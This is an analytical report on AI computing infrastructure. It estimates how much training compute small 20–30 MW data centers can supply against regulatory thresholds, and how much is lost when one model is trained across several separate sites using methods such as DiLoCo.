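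The record size for a single site has probably grown faster than the world's stock of chips. Colossus 1, the largest site in September 2024, had about 2.5% of the operating stock. Colossus 2 had nearly 4% in November 2026. But Epoch AI based its estimate of the record's growth rate on only ten records, each with its own margin of error. When it varied the data at random within those margins, the rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. At the bottom of that range, the largest site would be growing more slowly than the stock.

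The record is now likely to stand still for a while. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Three sites would then overtake it within a few months:

- Google's Goodnight site, with 2.0 million H100e in October 2027
- QTS Cedar Rapids, with 3.5 million in November 2027
- Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million in January 2028

If the world's stock keeps growing at its recent rate, Colossus 2's share will fall below 2% by September 2027. When the new sites open, the largest will again hold 3% to 4% of the total.

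These dates may slip. The same projections showed Prometheus reaching 1 million H100e in October 2026 and QTS Cedar Rapids opening with almost as much in November. In late November, Prometheus had only 770,000 H100e, and QTS Cedar Rapids was not among the five largest sites. Stargate Abilene did reach its projected size on time.

Even if the largest site stops growing for a while, most of the computing power added in 2027 will probably go to sites with more than 300,000 H100e, not to small sites. In the June projections, the number of these large sites rises from 7 at the end of May 2026 to 21 by the end of 2027. They are smaller than Colossus 2 but still more than ten times as large as a typical 30 MW site.

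### The demand for smaller sites

On September 18, 2026, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were looking for data centers of just 20 to 30 MW, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks. Other outlets, including Tom's Hardware, quickly repeated the report without independently confirming it. The Tom's Hardware article, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026), describes the small facilities as a stopgap while giant projects are under construction.

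The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn published a more detailed retelling, *OpenAI、Anthropic开始“抢小单”！AI算力争夺转向20–30MW小型数据中心*, by 李. Four people told CNBC that Anthropic had sought 20–30 MW sites in the United Kingdom and the Nordic countries. Two of them said OpenAI was exploring similar projects in the Nordics, and another source described talks by both companies in the United States. OpenAI did not confirm any particular deal but said it was building a varied supply of computing power because different tasks need different infrastructure.

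The main attraction of small sites is speed. Jabez Tan of Structure Research told CNBC that a company can often get a few megawatts at a site that already has power sooner than it can get a large block in one place. Large projects in the United States face local opposition, and land and electricity are scarce in much of Europe. Crusoe, which built the Abilene site for OpenAI, is also putting more effort into smaller data centers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by 李.

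The other reason is inference, which means running finished models for users. Training one model usually requires many chips to work closely together, while a company can send separate user requests to separate sites. Inference made up 9% of the world's data center workload in 2025, and training made up 14%. By 2030, inference is expected to reach 37% and training to stay at about 13%. 李 credits this forecast to Structure Research in one passage and to the property company JLL in another. Most chips that serve users can also train models, so small sites built for inference also add to the computing power available for training.

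Small sites can only supplement the leading labs' computing power. Anthropic has agreed to rent about 460 MW from the cloud company Nscale at one site in West Virginia, which is equivalent to about 15 sites of 30 MW each. Broadcom has committed to supply Anthropic with 5 GW of Google's chips, enough to fill more than 160 sites of 30 MW.

Smaller sites face some of the same obstacles as large ones. *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers* (Lorica, 2026) considers replacing a 1 GW campus with forty 25 MW sites. In a simulation for San Francisco, two AI sites totaling only 11 MW overloaded a transformer. A modeled 25 MW site near Houston had spare grid capacity at night but almost none on summer afternoons. Half of 55 utility pricing plans already classify customers of 25 MW or less as large. In parts of the eastern United States, a new rule counts related facilities within a mile as one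 if they total 50 MW or more.

Local opposition could push companies toward either small or large sites. A small site disturbs fewer neighbors, but a company that builds forty of them may face a dispute at each one. In Texas, which has more sites in the catalogue than any other state, the incoming governor has promised to pause approvals of new data centers, according to Lorica. A pause on all new sites would do little to favor small ones, but it would make space in existing buildings more valuable.

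National projects spread chips across more countries but usually put them at large sites. In the June projections, OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates reaches 2 million H100e in 2028. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans a site of roughly 1 GW in Inner Mongolia that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. China's government encourages companies to build in western regions, where electricity is cheaper. This policy moves computing power away from coastal cities and may concentrate it in fewer, larger campuses.

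Small sites will therefore probably gain computing power quickly in absolute terms, while their share of the world total changes little or falls. A long delay at the giant projects would be the strongest reason to expect a rising share, because companies would then need other sites for chips they had already ordered.

### Owners and users

Ownership has become more concentrated. The five companies' share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. This share doesn't show how many sites the chips occupy, since one owner can spread its chips over dozens of sites.

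The companies that develop the best-known models mostly rent their chips. Anthropic, for example, rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor formerly known as xAI. Anthropic also wants to lease and manage data centers itself. By June 2026 it had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements for US sites totaling more than 1 GW, according to The Star's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (2026), which cites a report by The Information. Thirteen sites totaling just over 1 GW would average nearly 80 MW each. If the agreements are finalized, a single developer would control computing power at many medium-sized sites, even where it doesn't own the buildings.

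The five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's operating total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e, Anthropic at least 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together they had 20% to 30% of the world total. The AI labs inside Google and Meta used perhaps another 15%, but this figure is little more than a guess, because both parent companies also use their chips for advertising and other products, and Google rents many of its chips to outside customers.

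The rest of the world's chips run recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, freely available models, and AI for fields such as biology and robotics. Some of the organizations using these chips could in principle switch to training a large language model, but most would first have to stop serving their customers.

The leading labs' share is growing, since OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. To show where this could lead, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's stock continues to triple. Their combined share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five.

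This calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the labs' budgets and the chip industry may not keep up with such growth for five years. But even under these assumptions, the computing power left for everyone else would grow about 50-fold.

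## What a single small site can train

One small site can train a model that passes either of the main legal thresholds. CoreWeave runs an AI data center on the site of a former factory in Dalton, Georgia. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Dalton 1 & 2* estimates its IT power at 28 MW, the capacity of its Nvidia B300 chips at about 32,000 H100e and its cost at $1.1 billion. At 30% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, a training run there could reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold in six days and the 10^26 threshold in about 60.

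Public projects are creating more sites with about this much computing power. The European Union is setting up 19 "AI Factories" for researchers and smaller companies, each with up to 25,000 H100e, according to interface, a think tank. A site with all 25,000 could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days if its many users let a single training run use all of it.

### Computing power per megawatt

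The first part of Colossus 2 is a well-documented example of how many chips a megawatt supports. A SpaceX stock market filing lists about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 MW of power, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes to be the power of the servers alone. That is 1.9 kW per chip. Other computing equipment adds 14%, for a total of 239 MW, or almost 2.2 kW per chip. At that rate, 1 MW supports 460 chips, or about 1,160 H100e, since each GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100e.

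Epoch AI's figures from late November 2026 give 1,180 H100e per MW for Colossus 2 as a whole. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which uses Trainium2 chips, has 790. The other three of the five largest sites have between 1,140 and 1,240.

A 25 MW site therefore holds roughly 20,000 to 30,000 H100e. In 100 days it could perform 1.0 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

With cooling and other overheads, a site with 25 MW of IT power needs 30 to 38 MW from the grid. If the power company supplies only 25 MW in total, 17 to 21 MW remain for computing, enough for 13,000 to 25,000 H100e.

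### 16-bit arithmetic and older chips

With 16-bit arithmetic, the same 25 MW site would perform 0.5 to 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days and would need 130 to 200 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

Older chips reduce the total further. The 17 MW building above, with 11,470 H100e, belongs to SpaceXAI, and Epoch AI's *xAI QTS Atlanta* lists 12,448 H100 and A100 chips there. The A100, from 2020, counts as only 0.32 H100e. It also has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so developers normally train on it in 16 bits. The same applies to the Huawei chips now running at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

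| Chips at a 25 MW site | H100e per MW | H100e at the site | Days to 10^26 FLOP, 8-bit | Days to 10^26 FLOP, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 and B300, as at Colossus 2 | 1,180 | 29,600 | 66 | 132 |
| Amazon Trainium2, as at New Carlisle | 790 | 19,700 | 99 | 198 |
| Nvidia H100 and some A100, as in Atlanta | 675 | 16,900 | 116 | 231 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C, as at Horinger | 480 | 11,900 | – | 328 |
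| Nvidia A100 only | 390 | 9,700 | – | 402 |

The A100 row is the least certain because it relies on Epoch AI's statement that the newer B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt. Even so, a 25 MW site full of A100s would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 40 days.

### How fast the requirements fall

Epoch AI found that the speed of AI chips in 16-bit arithmetic has risen by 36% a year. Its *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the energy efficiency of leading chips has risen by 40% a year. Efficiency grew more slowly between the A100 in 2020 and the B200 in 2024. It tripled, a gain of about 32% a year.

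Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. This rate probably overstates the gain for 8-bit training. Nvidia's GB300 scores a third higher on this measure than the GB200, although the two chips have the same 8-bit speed. The difference must come from another number format, most likely 4-bit arithmetic. Performance per dollar has also grown unevenly. It barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

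In the table below, speed, efficiency and computing power per dollar all improve by 37% a year after 2026, which is a little more optimistic than the 30% used for the supply paths to 2030. The 2024 row uses H100 chips, and the 2026 row uses B300 chips at 1,150 H100e per megawatt. The cost is $38 million per megawatt in every year, because Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed.

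| Year | Chips for 10^25 FLOP | IT power | Cost | Chips for 10^26 FLOP | IT power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,950 | 2.9 MW | $110 million | 19,500 | 29 MW | $1.1 billion |
| 2026 | 770 | 1.7 MW | $64 million | 7,700 | 17 MW | $640 million |
| 2028 | 410 | 0.9 MW | $34 million | 4,100 | 9 MW | $340 million |
| 2030 | 220 | 0.5 MW | $18 million | 2,200 | 5 MW | $180 million |

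All rows assume a 100-day run in 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilization. In 2030, the chips needed for 10^25 FLOP would fill about three of the 72-chip cabinets that Nvidia now sells.

The assumed growth rate makes only a modest difference by 2030. A run of 10^26 FLOP will need 6 MW if chips improve by 30% a year and 3.4 MW if they improve by 49% a year.

The costs cover the whole site, including land and buildings. About $26 million of the $38 million per megawatt pays for servers and networking, so a developer who moves into an existing data center needs roughly a third less money. Renting requires much less money up front. Spread evenly over four years, $640 million comes to about $44 million per 100 days, before electricity, staff and the owner's profit.

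Many sites will have less computing power per MW than the table shows, because their owners cannot get the most efficient chips or do not choose them. In the table, a new site in 2028 has about 2,160 H100e per MW. The capacity that Amazon is due to add at New Carlisle by early 2028 would have about 1,050 per MW, calculated from the projection in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. The building that Huawei is due to open at Horinger in February 2028 would have only about 270 per MW, according to Epoch AI's projection, which is fewer than the campus has now.

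Changing number formats also offers smaller gains, since Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below the 8 or 4 bits now in use.

### Memory and failures

A site also needs enough memory for the model. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^26 FLOP. In a common training setup, the chips store about 16 bytes for each parameter, which covers the parameter itself and the numbers used to adjust it, so this model takes up about 16 terabytes, plus working space. Around 60 B300 chips can hold it, and the Dalton site has more than 12,000.

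Memory is a tighter limit for very small clusters. Sixteen H100 chips together have 1.28 terabytes, enough for at most 80 billion parameters in the same setup. Developers can get around this by keeping part of the model in cheaper memory outside the chips. *MegaTrain*, a 2026 paper by Yuan and colleagues listed in Gwern's "AI hardware" directory, is on training models with over 100 billion parameters on a single chip. But one H100 would need more than 500 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so it would still be too slow for a large run.

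The chips that share a model must also exchange data quickly. Huawei links 384 of its Ascend processors into one large machine. About 42 of these machines, with 16,000 chips in total, would draw 23 MW, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. A small site thus has room for dozens of these machines, each able to hold a very large model.

Hardware failures are less of a problem at a small site than at a giant one. IFP expects that running hundreds of thousands of chips together will require new techniques for dealing with failures. If each chip fails equally often, the same run on a fiftieth of the chips takes 50 times as long and has about the same total number of failures, but each failure interrupts only a fiftieth as many chips. Developers save the model's state regularly, so they lose only the work done since the last save. A small site still has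 to keep the same equipment working for most of a year, perhaps with few technicians and spare parts.

### The cost of waiting

The main disadvantage of a small site is that training takes longer. If SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 2 for one run, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in 32 hours. A 25 MW site with the same chips would take 50 weeks to do what Colossus 2 could do in one week.

A mistake that goes unnoticed for three months at a small site may delay the run by three months, whereas a developer with a large site can stop a bad run, fix the problem and start again within days. Developers also need computing power for trial runs before the main run, and at a small site these trials delay the main run further.

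The finished model may also be out of date. Epoch AI estimates that better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. A competitor who starts a year later could match the model with a third of the compute.

### The limit on run length

The limit of 8.6 months on useful training time, mentioned earlier, comes from a simple calculation. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* considers a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline, so every month spent waiting for better chips is a month less of training. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a critical response, sets out the formula. If the run starts at time *S* and ends at the deadline *T*, and chips improve at a continuous rate *g*, the compute per dollar is proportional to

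(*T* − *S*) × e^(*gS*)

This is highest when *T* − *S* = 1/*g*, so the best length for a training run depends only on how fast chips improve. Progress in training methods has the same effect, and its rate is added to *g*.

Epoch AI assumes that each year chips give 1.35 times as much performance per dollar and training methods become 3 times as efficient. The natural logarithms of 1.35 and 3 are 0.30 and 1.10, which add up to 1.40. The best length for a training run is then 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months. In that time, a 25 MW site could perform 2.6 to 4.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

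The main reason to keep training runs short is that methods improve. If only chips improved, the best length would be 3.3 years. A developer who already owns a small site and cannot get newer chips would still benefit from waiting for better methods, which limits its runs to about 11 months, enough for 3.4 to 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer with access to neither new chips nor new methods would gain nothing by waiting, and could keep training until the chips wore out.

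Developers can also improve a run after it has started. The original version of *The longest training run* gave a limit on run length of 3 months for developers who could not upgrade their hardware during the run and 1.2 years for those who could. A reader of the LessWrong copy pointed out that a developer can load a saved model onto better hardware and continue, sometimes with a better training method too. Epoch AI now thinks developers can add new chips during a run, though this takes engineering work. A small site has little spare electricity for extra chips, so its owner would usually have to replace old ones. A new training method that requires a different model design may force the developer to start again.

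### How the meaning of "small" changes

If chips improve by 37% a year, a new 25 MW site will hold about 54,000 H100e in 2028 and 100,000 in 2030. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data center in the world had 80,000 H100e in August 2024 and 100,000 the following month, when Colossus 1 took the lead. A small site built in 2030 could therefore match the largest site of September 2024. It could perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, the amount used to train Grok 4.

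This growth applies only to sites that get new chips. If CoreWeave leaves the B300s in Dalton, the site will still have 32,000 H100e in 2030.

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If that continues, the gap between the largest training runs and what a 25 MW site can train will grow by a factor of about 3.6 every year, even if the site always has the newest chips. The site will still reach a fixed legal threshold faster with each generation of chips, and by 2030 it will take about 20 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

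## How one model is trained across separate sites, and what it costs

A developer who needs more computing power than one small site offers can link several. Ten sites with 30,000 H100e each have the same peak speed as one site with 300,000. But they train a model more slowly or less well, because chips in a training run must keep exchanging data, and connections between sites are far slower than those inside a building.

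### Why training needs constant communication

In each training step, the chips run the model on a batch of text and calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's errors. They then use the gradient to adjust all the parameters and start the next step with the adjusted model.

The simplest way to split this work is data parallelism. Every site holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The sites then average their gradients, so their copies stay identical after each update. But a gradient has one value for every parameter, so the data each site has to send at every training step grows with the size of the model.

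Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, over a typical home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second (Mbps). With 14.8 trillion tokens of training data and 63 million tokens per batch, training takes about 235,000 steps. In each step, a site sends and receives 671 billion values of 32 bits:

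2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 bits / (60 × 10^6 bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds

That is more than 8 days per step, or over 5,000 years for the whole run.

At 16 bytes per parameter, one copy of such a model takes up about 11 terabytes, the memory of more than 130 H100 chips. Few sites with that many chips would rely on a home connection. But even with a business connection of 10 gigabits per second (Gbps), the sites would spend 32 years exchanging data.

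### Synchronizing less often

The most effective remedy is to let each site take many training steps alone before the sites compare results. In local SGD (stochastic gradient descent), an older method, the sites periodically average their copies of the model. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a second kind of update.

All sites start a round with the same parameters. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps, then calculates how much each parameter has changed. The sites average these changes and apply the average to the starting parameters, adding momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds. Every site then starts the next round with the updated parameters.

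With 500 steps per round, the sites send 500 times less data. But the copies drift apart during a round, and their average is usually a little worse than a single model trained on all the data. According to Epoch AI, performance fell only slightly at 500 steps in the original DiLoCo experiments.

Later studies disagree about whether long rounds harm larger models more or less than smaller ones. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tried rounds of up to 300 steps. Longer rounds increased prediction error, but less so for larger models. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tried 1,000 steps and found little effect on a model with 160 million parameters, but noticeably worse results at 600 million and 1.5 billion. Very large models may therefore train well with rounds of a few hundred steps but not with rounds of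 a thousand.

### Staggering the exchange

Ordinary DiLoCo leaves the connection idle for most of a round and then sends everything at once. In the INTELLECT-1 run, the contributors' machines trained for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for 7, so their chips spent 16% of the time waiting.

Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the parameters into fragments and synchronizes each at a different step. The sites send the same total amount of data but spread it over the whole round, so they can use a slower connection. They also keep training while a fragment is being sent, and insert the averaged version a few steps later.

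Because of this overlap, each site works with slightly outdated information. *LACCO* (2026) compares several ways of handling the delay on a model with 134 million parameters. With 16 copies, the prediction error of its own method stayed within 1% of ordinary DiLoCo's, while that of another method, Eager DiLoCo, was almost 10% higher. In Eager DiLoCo, each site uses its own latest update in place of the delayed part of the average, and this estimate gets worse as the number of sites grows.

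### Compressing the data

Sites can also send fewer bits. With quantization, they round each value to a coarser scale. INTELLECT-1 used 8 bits per value instead of 32, and Streaming DiLoCo used 4. With sparsification, sites send only some of the values, such as the largest or a random selection.

Both methods discard information. A site can recover some of it with error feedback, which stores the difference between what the site calculated and what it sent, then adds that difference to a later message. Many small changes to a parameter in the same direction will eventually add up to one large enough to send.

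Applied to the DeepSeek-V3 example, these remedies reduce the total time spent sending data as follows:

| Method | 60 Mbps | 10 Gbps |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronizing at every step, 32 bits per value | 5,300 years | 32 years |
| Synchronizing every 500 steps | 11 years | 23 days |
| Also using 4 bits per value | 16 months | 3 days |
| Also sending only a quarter of the values | 4 months | 18 hours |

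The last row is simple arithmetic, and each added remedy may make the model slightly worse. But at 10 Gbps, synchronizing every 500 steps is almost enough by itself. If the sites keep training while they exchange data, the 23 days of transfers fit easily into a run of several months.

A simulation by Charles and colleagues supports this. To keep the chips computing at least half the time while training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, sites that synchronize at every step need a 324 Gbps connection. Sites that synchronize every 100 steps need 4.3 Gbps, and those that synchronize every 300 steps need 1.7 Gbps. Google DeepMind (2026) has trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbps. It considers those speeds relatively achievable with the existing internet connections between data centers.

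### Dividing the model between sites

In all the methods so far, every site needs enough memory for the whole model. Developers can avoid this with pipeline parallelism, which gives each site only some of the model's layers. The first site runs a piece of text through its layers and passes the intermediate results to the next, and corrections later travel back.

This method works better for large models. If engineers double the width of a model's layers, each site has to send twice as much data per token but does four times as much computing, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time. Pluralis Research, a startup, has found a way to compress the intermediate results up to 100-fold and used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters. But the sites depend on each other at every step, so one slow or broken site can hold up the rest.

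A more radical approach is to train each block of layers separately. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026), each block learns to predict the correct text from a version with a different amount of random noise. The blocks exchange no corrections during training and work in sequence only when the model is in use. On a small text-prediction task, the combined model's error was about 3% higher than a conventional model's. In a simulated internet network, the method did as well as perfect synchronization when 86% of updates arrived on time, and clearly worse when only 22% did. Toth and Oprisa's company, Spheroid Labs, is developing the method. The experiments are far too small to indicate how it would perform near a legal threshold.

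### Training that does not wait for every site

DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo still require all sites to keep the same pace. Small sites are likely to have different chips, and some may be available only part of the time. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, removes this requirement.

Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own speed. A central program on ordinary processors collects one fragment of the model at a time, averages the versions it has received and sends the result back. It waits for a minimum number of learners to respond, which can be as low as one, and then briefly for others if there is time to spare. The average gives more weight to learners that have processed more data. A learner that fails can copy the current model from another learner and rejoin.

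The team tested the method with eight learners on two types of Google chip. The slowest learners ran 18% behind the fastest, and the team also added random differences in speed. When the program waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. The flexible rule raised this to 100%, and the finished model scored about the same.

In another experiment, a training run started with four learners and sometimes added up to twelve more on borrowed chips. It finished in 62% of the original time, compared with 80% for conventional training with the same borrowed chips. Developers could therefore use sites that are free only at night or between other jobs.

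Fewer interruptions can also make up for some of the drawbacks of splitting a run. The team simulated training on 1.2 million chips, each of which failed once a year on average. Conventional training did useful work 58% of the time, and training with eight learners did so 88% of the time, or 1.5 times as much. With 150,000 chips, which is closer to what eight 30 MW sites could hold, the ratio was only 1.1.

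The finished models were about as good as conventionally trained ones. After training on 1 trillion tokens, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for conventional training. Such scores vary by a few tenths of a point from run to run, so a small drop in quality could easily go unnoticed. Prediction error is a more precise measure.

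### The splitting loss

The splitting loss is the factor by which training compute must rise to get the same model when a run is split across sites. The best basis for estimating it is the study by Charles and colleagues. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using one, two, four or eight copies that synchronized every 30 steps. They then fitted a formula to the prediction error:

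error ≈ 19.226 × *N*^−0.0985 × *M*^0.0116

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *M* the number of copies of the model, normally one per site. The error falls slowly as *N* grows, and rises even more slowly as *M* grows.

Because each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, its training compute was 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*². The number of parameters therefore grows with the square root of compute. To keep the error constant while *M* rises, a developer has to increase compute by

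splitting loss = *M*^(2 × 0.0116 / 0.0985) ≈ *M*^0.24

For eight copies this gives 1.6. Epoch AI uses the same study but arrives at 1.5, and extends this to about 6 at 10,000 sites. Its two figures fit a power law with an exponent of 0.195:

| Sites | Splitting loss, Epoch AI's figures (*M*^0.195) | Splitting loss, fitted formula (*M*^0.236) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
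| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 8.7 |

If either power law holds, adding sites always helps. With Epoch AI's exponent, doubling the number of equal-sized sites multiplies their effective computing power by about 1.75. A hundred sites with 1,000 H100e each would have 100,000 H100e in total and could train the same model as a single site with about 40,000.

### How far the formula has been tested

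Up to eight copies, the formula rests on careful experiments, but they show that the splitting loss also depends on the size of the model. The last column below converts the measured errors into compute, using the study's formula for conventional training:

| Parameters | Increase in error with eight copies | Approximate splitting loss |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.9% | 2.2 |
| 180 million | 2.3% | 1.6 |
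| 550 million | 1.7% | 1.4 |
| 2.4 billion | 1.1% | 1.25 |

Epoch AI's 1.5 is therefore a middle value for small models, and the largest model in the table lost only half as much. But the loss may not disappear at frontier scale. With four copies, the increase in error was about 0.3% at both 2.4 billion and 10 billion parameters. The researchers did not tune the 10-billion-parameter model's settings directly, which may have hidden a further improvement.

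All these runs were small. The 10-billion-parameter model took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and the Google team's 5-billion-parameter model with eight learners took about 3 × 10^22. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is more than 300 times the larger figure.

Beyond eight copies, the simple power law starts to fail. In Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, the experiments go up to 96 copies. The study compares several optimizers, the rules that turn a gradient into a change in the parameters. AdamW is the standard one in DiLoCo and the one that Charles and colleagues used. SOAP and SPlus are newer. For a model with 512 million parameters, the increase in error over conventional training with the same optimizer was:

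| Copies | Fitted formula | AdamW | SOAP | SPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 3.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 32 | 4.1% | 5.3% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 64 | 4.9% | 8.9% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| 96 | 5.4% | 12% | 4.4% | 2.1% |

At eight copies, the AdamW result matches the 1.7% that Charles and colleagues measured on a model of similar size. After that, each doubling raises the error by more than the one before, whereas in the formula every doubling raises it by the same amount. *LACCO* shows the same pattern in ordinary DiLoCo, where the error rose by 0.7% from two to four copies, 2.3% from four to eight and 3.8% from eight to sixteen.

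The study by Belilovsky and colleagues includes only two model sizes, so converting its errors into compute gives rough figures. With AdamW, 96 copies would have a splitting loss of about 16, and going from 64 to 96 copies would lose more compute to splitting than the extra chips would add. Newer optimizers do far better. SPlus had the lowest error of any method at 96 copies, and SOAP had the lowest in conventional training. Comparing these two gives a splitting loss of about 2.4, almost exactly what Epoch AI's power law predicts for 96 sites.

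The main problem appears to be that each copy processes too little data per step. The copies split a batch of fixed size, so with 96 copies each one processed only about 21,000 tokens at a time. The resulting gradients are noisy, and AdamW adjusts each copy to its own noise before the sites average the results. Drift during long rounds cannot be the whole explanation, because AdamW's error rose by almost 10% with 64 copies of a 178-million-parameter model even when the copies synchronized after every step.

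Large runs have an advantage here because they use larger batches. If 96 sites shared DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens, each would still process about 650,000 tokens. In the same experiments, using many copies degraded results less when the model was larger, whichever optimizer was used. Researchers are also improving the averaging step, which *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) identifies as the source of DiLoCo's losses.

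A splitting loss between 1.2 and 1.6 is therefore well supported for about ten sites, at least for models much smaller than those at the frontier. At 100 sites, 2.5 is a reasonable estimate for a developer who uses the best available methods, but a less skilled developer could lose several times as much. The figure of 6 at 10,000 sites is a guess, because the formula behind it was fitted to at most eight copies and is applied here to more than a thousand times as many.

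### Fast private links

A company that can lay its own fiber-optic cables can avoid most of the loss from splitting training across sites. If the links are fast enough, the sites can average their gradients at every step, as they would in one building.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical network of data centers next to 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of fiber. Each plant has 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. Together the sites have 10 GW, enough for a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. The model in this example has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.

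Epoch AI estimates that batches larger than about 1.1 billion tokens would bring little further benefit in this run. At that batch size, training takes about 1.8 million steps of just under 5 seconds each. Synchronization has to take less than a quarter of a second per step to add no more than 5% to the length of the run.

Distance uses up little of that time. Light in fiber travels 1 km in 5 microseconds, so a signal crosses the 4,800 km in 24 milliseconds. Sending the gradient at 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, takes about 190 milliseconds, which brings the total to about 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

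Epoch AI estimates that the fiber would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. Together, that is less than 1% of the cost of the data centers, even excluding the roughly $150 billion for chips. Most of the fiber cost is for digging, at about $53,000 per km, compared with about $6,700 per km for the cable.

The same method gives a rough answer for 30 MW sites, although the smallest of the 23 sites is ten times that size. Suppose a company links ten 30 MW sites, with 300,000 H100e in total, by 1,000 km of fiber and trains a model with 1 trillion parameters. With batches of 63 million tokens, each step takes about 2 seconds. To exchange 16-bit gradients in a tenth of a second, the company needs about 160 terabits per second, which three or four pairs of fibers can carry. Digging would cost about $53 million, or 0.5% of the sites' cost of roughly $11 billion.

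Money is therefore a minor obstacle for a large company. Permits are a bigger one, since a long cable crosses many jurisdictions, and each added link can fail. A single campus is also safer if future training methods need more communication. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest sites they can get power for and to link several sites only when they have no better option. However, requests in the United States to connect 200 MW or more to the grid take over 55 months to process, which could push companies toward linking smaller sites.

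Large companies already train across several buildings or sites. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings using data parallelism. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes three Google campuses about 15 miles apart around Omaha and Council Bluffs, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. It forecast that the four would form a single training cluster of about 1 GW by 2026. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart, and Microsoft is building a private network for training across distant regions.

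Equipment makers now treat such links as a separate market. In *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, Shilov (2026) reported in November that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks that connect AI clusters across regions.

Developers can combine private links with DiLoCo. If 100 sites form ten groups with fast links inside each, each group can train a single copy of the model. The splitting loss then depends on ten copies instead of 100, and by Epoch AI's power law it falls from 2.5 to about 1.6. The developer needs fast cables only between neighboring sites and can use ordinary connections between groups.

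### Why reinforcement learning splits more easily

The methods so far are for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the chips' time goes into generating attempts.

Sites can generate attempts at problems without communicating with each other. Each site needs the current model and a list of problems, and sends back only text. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Downloading it takes about 2.4 hours at 60 Mbps or 51 seconds at 10 Gbps, and the site can then use it to produce many attempts. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, which a home connection can upload in a few thousandths of a second.

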